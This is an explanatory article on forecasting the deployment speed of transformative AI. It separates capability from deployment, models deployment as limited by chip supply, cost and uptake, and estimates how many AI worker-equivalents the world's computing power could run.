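# Forecasting how fast transformative AI can be deployed at scale

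## What is being forecast when people ask how fast transformative AI could be deployed?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky gave this definition in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Later forecasters often replace it with something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or AI doing a substantial fraction of all cognitive work. Both kinds of definition describe an effect, so a system does not count as transformative, however capable it is, until it has changed the world outside the laboratory.

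Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its ability to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses similar wording in its charter, but some forecasters' definitions are stricter than others. In a report with the Centre for Future Generations, the American research organisation RAND (2025) counts only cognitive work, and by that definition considers 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AGI, with an earlier date possible. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Other definitions depend on economic results, which makes AGI harder to distinguish from transformative AI. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, lists two of these: $100 billion in profits, and growth of 10% a year in world output.

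Most published forecasts are about AGI or something near it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, focuses mainly on AGI. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus also try to predict when AGI will arrive, but their criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of the brain's, forecasts transformative AI, yet the RAND review reports its median of around 2050 as a date for AGI. A smaller body of work forecasts AI's consequences directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 people with a strong forecasting record and 401 members of the public between October 2025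 and February 2026.

### Capability, deployment and visible change

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from a new AI capability to its effects on society into three stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, most likely inside the company that developed it. "Operational deployment" is when people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows, but society at large has not yet felt much effect. "Societal transformation onset" is when AI begins to have a measurable and sizeable effect on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

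They illustrate the difference with a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". If a company has an AGI running on its own premises in late 2029, the researcher is right. But the company may keep the system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. Or it may offer the system for sale when there are too few chips to run many copies, or find that customers use it for only a small part of their work. Any of these could leave employment statistics almost unchanged for years, and if that lasts until 2045, the economist is right too. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so they can appear to disagree about AI when they are predicting the dates of different events.

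Anyone who accepts both forecasts in the example also accepts a gap of about 15 years between them. Someone who expects a gap of three years must reject at least one of the forecasts. The disagreement is then about the length of the gap, and Sarma and colleagues are cautious about estimating it. They cite economic historians who found that sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first American factories were electrified, but they doubt that software delivered over the internet must take as long.

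Even the date when AI becomes capable enough is hard to pin down. Laboratory tests can show that a system performs a narrow task, but it is much less clear that they can show broad competence in real work. The technology outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, according to a Romanian press report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The pollsters defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is small, and the result is mostly useful as a sign that researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

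Deployment is even harder to date, because it is a matter of degree. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tries it, whether or not anybody uses it for that. *Deployment* is AI doing real work in products and workflows, measured by the amount of work done. *Adoption* is the decision of people or firms to use AI, and it varies in breadth (how many use it) and depth (how much of their work it does). If 80% of a firm's staff use an AI system and it does 5% of each user's work, adoption is broad, but AI does only 4% of the firm's work, assuming every employee does an equal amount.

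### How much the wording of the target matters

The best-known evidence comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when the same would hold for every occupation, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

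The researchers put 69 years between machines beating people at every task and machines beating them at every occupation. This is strange, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the second should happen at the same time as the first or soon after.

Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and an occupation counted as automatable once machines *could* be built to do it better and more cheaply. The time needed for deployment therefore cannot explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues explain it that way when they write that the estimate for full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". They disclose that large language models wrote most of their first drafts and that the human team then checked facts and citations against the originals. The team seems to have missed this error, which is a reason to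 check the cited source before relying on a figure from their review.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents to the question about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may make full automation feel further away. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some respondents may have read the occupations question as being about adoption, despite the instruction. If so, part of the 69 years is a forecast of deployment, but nobody can tell how much.

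The gap found in 2023 also appears in other rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, put full automation of labour about 120 years away, far later than the date for tasks. For the newest round, a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, from 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table compares these dates with those Grace and colleagues report for the earlier rounds.

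| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

None of these dates is very reliable to the exact year. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. In the 2024 round, only about 10% of the invited researchers responded.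 Portfolio reports that the organisers think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey uses to find participants.

The survey shows that a small change in how the target is described can move the answer by half a century or more. It does not estimate how long deployment takes, so a forecaster who subtracts 2047 from 2116 to get that figure is mistaken.

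### The units of speed

Forecasters state the speed of deployment in at least four units, and the unit often gives away which stage they have in mind.

One quantity people forecast is the share of tasks or working time that AI can do or will assist with. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. These percentages measure capability, since no employer had to use the output. A forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of forecasters, is about use. As quoted by Portfolio, experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working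 hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. This forecast does not measure how much work AI will take over, because it counts hours in which AI only assists.

For cognitive work, a forecaster can count worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour in November 2026 (an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps). This ratio measures effort, so it can be read as a count of worker-equivalents only if a workday of agent effort yields as much useful work as a person's workday.

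AI needs a body to do physical work, so forecasters count the robots built each year. The number in use at any time is the total built so far, minus those that have worn out.

The broadest measure is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. GDP growth belongs to the stage of societal transformation and reflects AI's effect only after firms are using it. It also combines that effect with everything else that influences economic growth.

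Worker-equivalents, robots and GDP can all grow exponentially for a time, and for these it helps to turn a growth rate into a doubling time. If a quantity grows continuously at a rate g, then after T years it has multiplied by e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. Setting this equal to 2 and taking the natural logarithm gives

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g.

METR lists 10% annual growth in world output among the economic definitions of AGI. At that rate, with continuous compounding, the world economy doubles in about 6.9 years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth.

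Published statistics usually give growth from one year to the next rather than a continuous rate. An annual rate r corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r), so an economy that grows 10% a year doubles in 7.3 years. The difference between the two rates hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, but it does matter at the rates in some forecasts of robot production. Output that grows 100% a year doubles in exactly one year, but putting 100% into the doubling-time formula without converting it to a continuous rate gives a little over eight months.

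A doubling time also assumes that the growth rate stays constant. A share of tasks cannot grow at a constant rate for long because it cannot exceed 100%, which is one reason forecasts of adoption follow an S-shaped curve and forecasts of robot stocks often do not.

### Where capability stands in late 2026

This matters in practice because AGI may not be a long way off. The best systems now complete AI research and development tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic, another leading developer, whose own figure is that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026. Today's systems still have many weaknesses, and AI research is about the easiest place to deploy them. The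 work is mostly digital, success is often simple to measure, and the firms know their own workflows and gain an edge over competitors by automating them. A hospital or a building contractor has few of these advantages. But AI is now close enough to being able to do a good deal of desk work that employers and governments have to plan for the gap between capability and deployment. They can learn little about how many years they have from a forecast that stops at the arrival of AGI.

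## Why estimate physical limits, costs and human choices separately?

AI takes over a piece of work only if there are enough chips or robots to do it, if AI does it more cheaply or better than the alternative, and if people allow it and choose to use it. A forecaster can estimate these conditions one at a time and then combine them:

D = min(S, a × V)

D is deployment at a given date. S is supply, or the physical ceiling, which is the most work that chips, power, factories and materials would allow at that date if everyone wanted it. V is the volume of work for which AI is cheaper or better, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. The letter a is uptake, the share of V (from 0 to 1) that people permit and take up. D, S and V are in worker-equivalents, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets.

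In an invented example, the world can supply 50 million worker-equivalents of AI, AI is profitable for 30 million worker-equivalents of work, and uptake is 20%. Deployment is then 6 million, and doubling the number of chips would not raise it, because most of the existing supply is unused. If uptake rises to 90%, deployment rises to 27 million. If costs then fall until AI is profitable for 80 million and uptake is complete, demand is 80 million but deployment reaches only 50 million, because supply is now the binding constraint.

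| Invented case (millions of worker-equivalents) | S | V | a | a × V | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the chips | 100 | 30 | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| Higher uptake | 50 | 30 | 90% | 27 | 27 |
| Lower costs and full uptake | 50 | 80 | 100% | 80 | 50 |

Past growth in deployment reflects only the smaller of supply and demand at the time, so forecasts that extend it can mislead. Economists know this problem from markets where supply and demand do not balance. Fair and Jaffee (1972) point out in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* that the quantity traded in such markets need not equal what buyers wanted or what sellers offered.

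The quantity sold can be a misleading measure of demand when supply is limited, as it was for telephones in Israel. Applications had exceeded supply since 1949, according to *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions* (Jain, Mahajan and Muller, 1991), and the paper's model implies an average wait of 3.7 years. Between 1969 and 1979 the telephone company installed about 44,000 lines a year, which on a chart looks like a market that has stopped growing. Once the company expanded, installations reached 105,000 a year.

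The Forecasting Research Institute describes forecasts of AI's economic effects as joint forecasts of how capable AI will be and how it will spread through the economy. It tried to separate the two by asking for forecasts at fixed levels of capability. Experts' disagreement about the long run came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon they expected it. This leaves open whether they disagree about chips, costs or people's willingness to use AI.

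### What is uncertain about each term

The evidence for S is mostly engineering and accounting data on how many chips the factories make, how much power each chip draws, and how long a new plant takes to build. The range is fairly narrow for the next two or three years, because a large factory that will be producing by then is usually already under construction. After that, the range widens quickly.

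Hydrogen is a useful comparison. *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) simulated the growth of electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen with electricity, assuming that they spread about as fast as wind and solar power had. The European Union's target of 100 gigawatts by 2030 lay outside the whole range of results, but the results for 2040 varied widely, with the middle half running from 94 to 330 gigawatts.

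To estimate V, a forecaster can look up today's wages and the cost of running an AI system, but has to model how far that cost will fall, how reliable the system will be, and how much more work people will order once it is cheap. The forecaster must also calculate V from what AI costs to supply, before any shortage raises the price. In the last row of the table, sellers could raise the price until only 50 million worker-equivalents of work were still profitable. A forecaster who took that 50 million as V would wrongly conclude that more chips would add nothing, when they would allow another 30 million worker-equivalents to be used. *Understanding Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Constraints and Price Feedback*, a study of the Toyota Prius hybrid car in the United States, models price changes of this kind alongside waiting lists.

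Uptake depends on behaviour and politics, and people don't always adopt a technology that would clearly save them money. The 2001 *Working Group III* report from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, cites engineering studies which found that efficient light bulbs, insulated hot-water tanks and better refrigerators could cut household electricity use by about 40% and save people money. Yet some people lack the information to choose them, some dislike how they look or perform, and some will not pay up front for later savings. Forecasters can learn from such cases, but can't get a figure for AI from them as they can from a count of chip factories. Legislatures can also change the laws that affect uptake quickly.

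### Upper bounds and predictions

This is why a forecaster can usually state an upper bound on deployment with more confidence than a central estimate. Uptake cannot exceed 1, and deployment cannot exceed S whatever people decide. In terms of probability, for any number x,

P(D > x) ≤ P(S > x).

Someone who is 95% sure that supply will stay below 50 million worker-equivalents should be at least 95% sure that deployment will too, even if they have no opinion about costs or uptake. The same reasoning applies to V, which is also an upper bound on deployment.

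A central estimate needs all three terms, and errors in a and V multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that V is between 20 and 60 million and uptake (a) is between 10% and 90%. Then a × V could be anywhere from 2 million to 54 million, and a ceiling of 50 million would remove only the top 4 million of that range.

Central estimates can also mislead when growth follows an S-shaped curve. In the hydrogen simulations, capacity stays low for years and then climbs steeply. Around 2038, most of the European paths are therefore either still low or already high, and their average would be a capacity that few of them are near.

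But an upper bound only rules out higher values, and the true figure may be far below it. For example, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), estimates the "technical potential" of each energy source. NLR's *Energy Technical Potential* defines this as the energy a technology could generate given its performance and the limits set by terrain, environment and land use. pv magazine's *US: 200,000 GW of solar could be installed* (2012) reports a technical potential of 280,613 terawatt-hours a year for large solar plants in rural areas. NREL's *U.S. Renewable Energy Technical Potentials* warns that such estimates do not represent the level of generation that "might actually be deployed".

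The laboratory's "economic potential" is far smaller, because it includes only the part of the technical potential that would earn more than it costs to generate. At 2014 costs, renewables of all kinds had an economic potential of 820 terawatt-hours beyond what existing plants produced, or nearly 20% of American electricity generation, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. By comparison, the technical potential of rural solar alone was more than 60 times that year's total generation. According to NLR's *Renewable Energy Economic Potential*, the economic measure leaves out market dynamics, customer demand and most policy, so the 820 terawatt-hours are not a forecast.

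In energy research, "technical potential" corresponds roughly to S and "economic potential" to V. The IPCC adds "market potential", the amount to expect under forecast market conditions with the usual barriers in place, which is close to a × V. The match is inexact because economic potential is by definition part of technical potential, whereas AI could be profitable for more work than the world's chips can do. The deployment formula therefore has to take a minimum. S is also a much tighter limit because it applies to a particular year, while technical potential has no date. The technical potential of American solar power, for example, is how much electricity the land could produce from sunlight, regardless of how many panels factories can make by 2030. S is most useful where it contradicts a plan, as the hydrogen model did with the 2030 target.

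### Where the terms depend on one another

Costs, human choices and supply all affect one another, so a change in one term of the formula can change the others. This makes the formula harder to use, and it might invalidate the upper bound or only change its value.

Permits are a human decision, but they lengthen the construction of power plants and data centres and so reduce supply. If the ceiling S is based on the shortest construction time that engineering allows, waiting for permits can only keep actual supply below it. But forecasters often take construction times from recent projects, which include the wait. S is then a ceiling only if permits keep taking as long as before, and a government that waived them could push deployment past it.

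Savings rates raise the same issue in models that look purely physical. How fast an automated economy can grow depends on how much of its output people reinvest rather than consume. If a model assumes today's savings rate, people could exceed its growth limit by saving more. Assuming the highest possible reinvestment gives a higher limit that holds whatever people decide to save. Odenweller and colleagues tested a comparable assumption by rerunning their hydrogen model with growth rates from wartime aircraft production, the French nuclear programme and other exceptional efforts. They found that electrolysers could then overcome the shortage quickly. Their first range described ordinary effort, so an emergency programme could exceed it without breaking any physical law.

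Expected demand matters because companies build chip factories only if they think they can sell the chips. *Managing Demand and Sales Dynamics in New Product Diffusion Under Supply Constraint* (Ho, Savin and Terwiesch, 2002) models a firm that must choose its production capacity before launch and cannot change it afterwards. Its sales cannot exceed either demand or available supply. In the invented example, manufacturers who expected 20% uptake would have had no reason to prepare for 50 million worker-equivalents and might have built enough for 8 million. If uptake then jumped to 90%, deployment would stop at 8 million until new factories opened, although the formula gives 27 million.

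Deployment still cannot exceed min(S, a × V), because S is what manufacturers could have built, but in this case it is below that limit rather than equal to it. For a date only a year or two away, a forecaster should therefore replace S with the capacity that companies have installed or ordered.

Shortages can also reduce later uptake. In the model by Ho and colleagues, only customers who have received the product recommend it to others, so unfilled orders slow the spread of demand. In the Israeli data, people on the waiting list seem to have discouraged others from applying. A forecaster who assumes that unmet demand will persist until supply catches up may therefore be too optimistic. This effect lowers a, but the upper bound still holds.

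Capable AI may instead ease its own adoption. It could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, train the staff, or prepare the evidence a regulator asks for. Uptake might then rise much faster than it did for earlier technologies, but it still cannot exceed 1, so S and V continue to limit deployment. V may also rise, because costs usually fall as producers gain experience. The IPCC describes this effect for clean technologies, where adoption makes more uses worthwhile. A value of V based on today's costs is therefore not a safe upper bound for later years.

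AI's effect on supply is the more serious problem for the method. If AI researchers, human or artificial, find a way to run the same system on half the computing power, the existing chips support twice as many worker-equivalents as the forecaster calculated. This raises the true ceiling, so deployment can exceed the published estimate. Climate researchers deal with a similar problem by defining separate limits. The IPCC (2007) limits technical potential to practices already demonstrated, while "physical potential" is a theoretical limit that also relies on new technologies. The panel concedes that in practice physical potential is sometimes a "rather uncertain upper limit". An estimate of AI's ceiling also needs to state what technology it assumes. An estimate based on today's technology is fairly firm but progress may overtake it, while one that allows generously for future inventions is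 less likely to be exceeded but may be too high to be of much use.

Limits can also reinforce each other. Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints*, used eight models of the economy and climate to study limits on how fast technologies can grow and on what governments can enforce. They measured difficulty by the carbon price needed to stay within a fixed emissions budget. Technological limits alone changed that price by less than a factor of two in most models. Limits on government alone raised it two- to threefold in countries with the most effective governments, and both together raised it three- to fourfold. This is because when weakly governed countries cut emissions slowly, the others must cut sooner and then run into the limits on how fast they can build wind and solar power.

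A forecaster who applies the deployment formula only to world totals can overestimate deployment. Suppose one market has a supply of 40 million worker-equivalents and demand for 10 million, while another has a supply of 10 million and demand for 40 million. Supply and demand both total 50 million, so the formula gives a deployment of 50 million. If supply cannot move between the markets, only 10 million can be deployed in each, for a true total of 20 million. The 50 million figure is still a valid upper bound, but a loose one. Computing power can switch fairly easily from one kind of desk work to another, but it cannot lay bricks without a robot, so forecasters need to estimate the supply of chips and the supply of robots separately.

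## How many AI workers could the world's computing power run?

Desk work needs no robot, so its physical ceiling S depends mainly on how many AI chips exist and how much work each one can do. A forecaster can calculate it from four numbers:

N = C × i × u / w

N is the number of worker-equivalents, and C is the computing power of all AI chips running at top speed. A share i of that computing power goes to inference (running finished models) rather than training. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, and w is the computing power one worker-equivalent needs, averaged over the year.

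Engineers measure computing power in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one of the additions or multiplications that a neural network performs. One petaFLOP per second (PFLOP/s) is 10^15 FLOP per second. The world's stock is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that performs about 2 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. In January 2026 the stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Chip makers rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates them from revenue and prices. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

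Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 39 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which would make C about 78 million PFLOP/s.

Figures for the inference share (i) and utilisation (u) are harder to find. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power for inference, with chips running at 5% to 30% of their top speed. Its central figures imply a utilisation of about 12%. If the world's chips had the same inference share and utilisation, about 4.1 million PFLOP/s would be available to run AI workers.

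### Starting from the brain

One way to choose w is to estimate how much computing the human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 1 PFLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the brain's performance, but his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) converts this into workers per machine. A current server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a server can run for all 8,760, so w is 2,000/8,760, or about 0.23 PFLOP/s. One server then replaces about 130 workers.

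Binder uses the server's top speed and so in effect assumes a utilisation of 100%. At 12%, the same server replaces about 16 people.

Dividing the world's 4.1 million PFLOP/s by 0.23 PFLOP/s per worker gives about 18 million worker-equivalents. If Carlsmith's figure lies in the middle of his range, matching the brain could take as little as 0.01 PFLOP/s or as much as 100. The world could then run as many as 1.8 billion worker-equivalents or as few as 180,000, which is less than a tenth of the staff of the world's largest employer.

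Carlsmith's estimate covers only hardware, and someone still has to write software that uses the hardware as well as the brain does. The estimate may also be too high for some jobs, since Binder points out that AI already needs less computing power than a human brain on many tasks.

### Starting from tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI used tokens to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, its main model in 2025.

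OpenAI probably had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The estimate from usage data is similar. ChatGPT handles about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens. Software that calls the model directly adds another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

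Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a person's working day in two ways. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks from METR that take a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Its combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

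These 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, every day of the year. If each instead works 2,000 hours a year, as Binder assumes, the number of workers rises to about 10 million and w is about 0.0113 PFLOP/s. The table applies both values of w to the estimated world stock at the end of 2026.

| Step | From the brain | From tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of all AI chips (million PFLOP/s) | 78 | 78 |
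| After 44% for inference | 34 | 34 |
| After 12% utilisation | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| PFLOP/s per worker-equivalent | 0.23 | 0.0113 |
| Worker-equivalents | 18 million | 360 million |

The answers differ by a factor of 20, entirely because of w. Epoch AI puts the gap between the methods at a factor of about 500, but its own estimates, 7 million workers from the token-based method and 100,000 from the brain-based one, differ by a factor of only 70. With the same working hours for both kinds of worker, most of the difference between 70 and 20 disappears.

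The factor of 20 comes from two differences that partly cancel. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second and thinks at about eight tokens a second, it uses about 120 trillion FLOP per token. Epoch AI's medians imply that GPT-5 uses about 530 billion, roughly 230 times less. But GPT-5 uses about 11 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, so its total computation is about 20 times less (230 / 11).

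The 360 million figure isn't better established than the brain estimate, even though it is based on a real product. It covers only tasks that AI can already do, mostly in software, whereas the brain estimate is meant to cover everything a person's mind can do. An AI able to do the rest of a job might need a much larger model or far more tokens. Epoch AI's confidence interval, scaled up to the world in the same way, runs from about 20 million to 16 billion, which makes the figure nearly as uncertain as Carlsmith's.

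Prices and revenues give a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, did an hour's worth of human work for $1 to $10. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, expect the leading developers' revenues to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold annually, which implies about $200 billion a year at the end of 2026. That would buy 20 to 200 billion hours of work a year, or 10 to 100 million worker-equivalents. This estimate is closer to actual deployment than to the maximum that the world's computing power could run, because it counts only what customers pay for. It is crude because the prices date from 2025 and much of the revenue pays for conversation rather than finished tasks.

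### Memory as the limit on each chip

Both calculations measure a chip's capacity in operations, but an AI agent may run out of memory first. An agent that has spent an hour on a piece of software has a long record of what it has read and done, which the system must keep in memory and consult as the work continues. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens used by agents come from such stored text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Stored tokens need much less arithmetic than new ones but still take up memory. Limited memory is one reason utilisation is so low. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes chips that run well below both their top arithmetic speed and their top memory speed because they lack the memory capacity to do more at once.

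*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses an index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP. The index measures how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens in storage and adds about 1,000 new ones (Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much as its older H200, and the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

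A forecast that extends the 4.6-fold growth will probably be too high. Much of that growth came from the switch from Hopper to Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI expects only a 2.2-fold gain per chip from the next step. The index also measures potential performance. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 served only about half as many requests as the index implied.

NVIDIA reports a much larger difference between the two chips: 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200. These figures come from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which replays real coding sessions and counts how many a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The GB300's advantage is 41-fold on this test but eightfold on another measure, so the number of agents per chip depends heavily on the model, the software and how long users will wait.

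Li and Bye estimated how many agents the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor, converted them into GB300-equivalents, and multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result as 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. An agent can run 168 hours a week, so these would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

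Agents are often faster than people, but somebody may have to correct or redo their work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The figure of 140 to 700 million worker-equivalents therefore applies only to jobs that agents can do about as well and as fast as people.

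### Better software, harder tasks

The computing needed for a given task falls quickly as developers get the same result from smaller models and fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware. If w fell as fast, the same chips could run about 13 times as many workers after a year.

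But once a model can work alone for hours, people give it tasks that take hours, and these use far more tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that agents' token use on OpenRouter rose 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, while people's rose 2.8-fold. These figures cover only one platform, and the growth comes from more tasks as well as longer ones.

Li and Bye estimate that the chips that could run 33 to 171 million top-tier agents could instead run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. An employer who needs the best model for a difficult job can run only 1/11 to 1/58 as many agents on the same chips.

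A forecaster should therefore specify the kind of work before projecting w. A steep fall in w is a reasonable assumption for routine work that today's models do well. For work at the edge of what AI can do, w may hardly fall at all, because developers use the savings to make models more capable. The ceiling for the same chips in the same year could then be billions of worker-equivalents for answering customers' questions but only tens of millions for running a research project.

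### Competition from training

Li and Bye's estimate of 140 to 700 million AI workers assumes that every chip runs agents, but AI companies need many of the same chips to train and test their next models. If only 44% of computing power went to inference, as at OpenAI, the range would fall to about 60 to 310 million. For their revenue estimates, Li and Bye assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers, which would leave 28 to 140 million.

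The larger range is the right one for a strict ceiling, because a company could move most of its chips from training to inference if customers paid enough. But it would risk falling behind its competitors, and automated research may make that choice harder. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, the leading company runs about a million superintelligent AI researchers at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power. A growing share of computing power in the scenario goes to automating research, even though running the AI researchers themselves takes little of it.

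OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI suggests that the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems that generate images or recommend videos, among other uses. The leading companies can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a few years by outbidding other users. They seem to be doing so. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while new capacity grows about 2.5-fold.

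### How fast the stock of chips can grow

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That rate is now too high to extrapolate. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. The total grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, which suggests that it has nearly slowed to the growth rate of chip sales.

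The early AI boom was easier to supply because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026). Much of that slack is now gone. An AI chip needs a processor die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor dies. AI companies can still take dies from makers of phones and computers, but they can get more memory and packaging only if somebody builds more capacity.

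| Input | Recent figures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers for chips shipped in 2025 | About 16 weeks from fabrication to shipment |
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000–40,000 a year earlier | About 8 weeks from packaging to shipment |
| HBM | $35 billion market in 2025, up from $18 billion | At least 8 weeks before shipment |
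| Data centres | Record power capacity of a single site doubles every 10 months | Under two years from empty land for the largest |
| Capital | AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% | Must be raised before construction |

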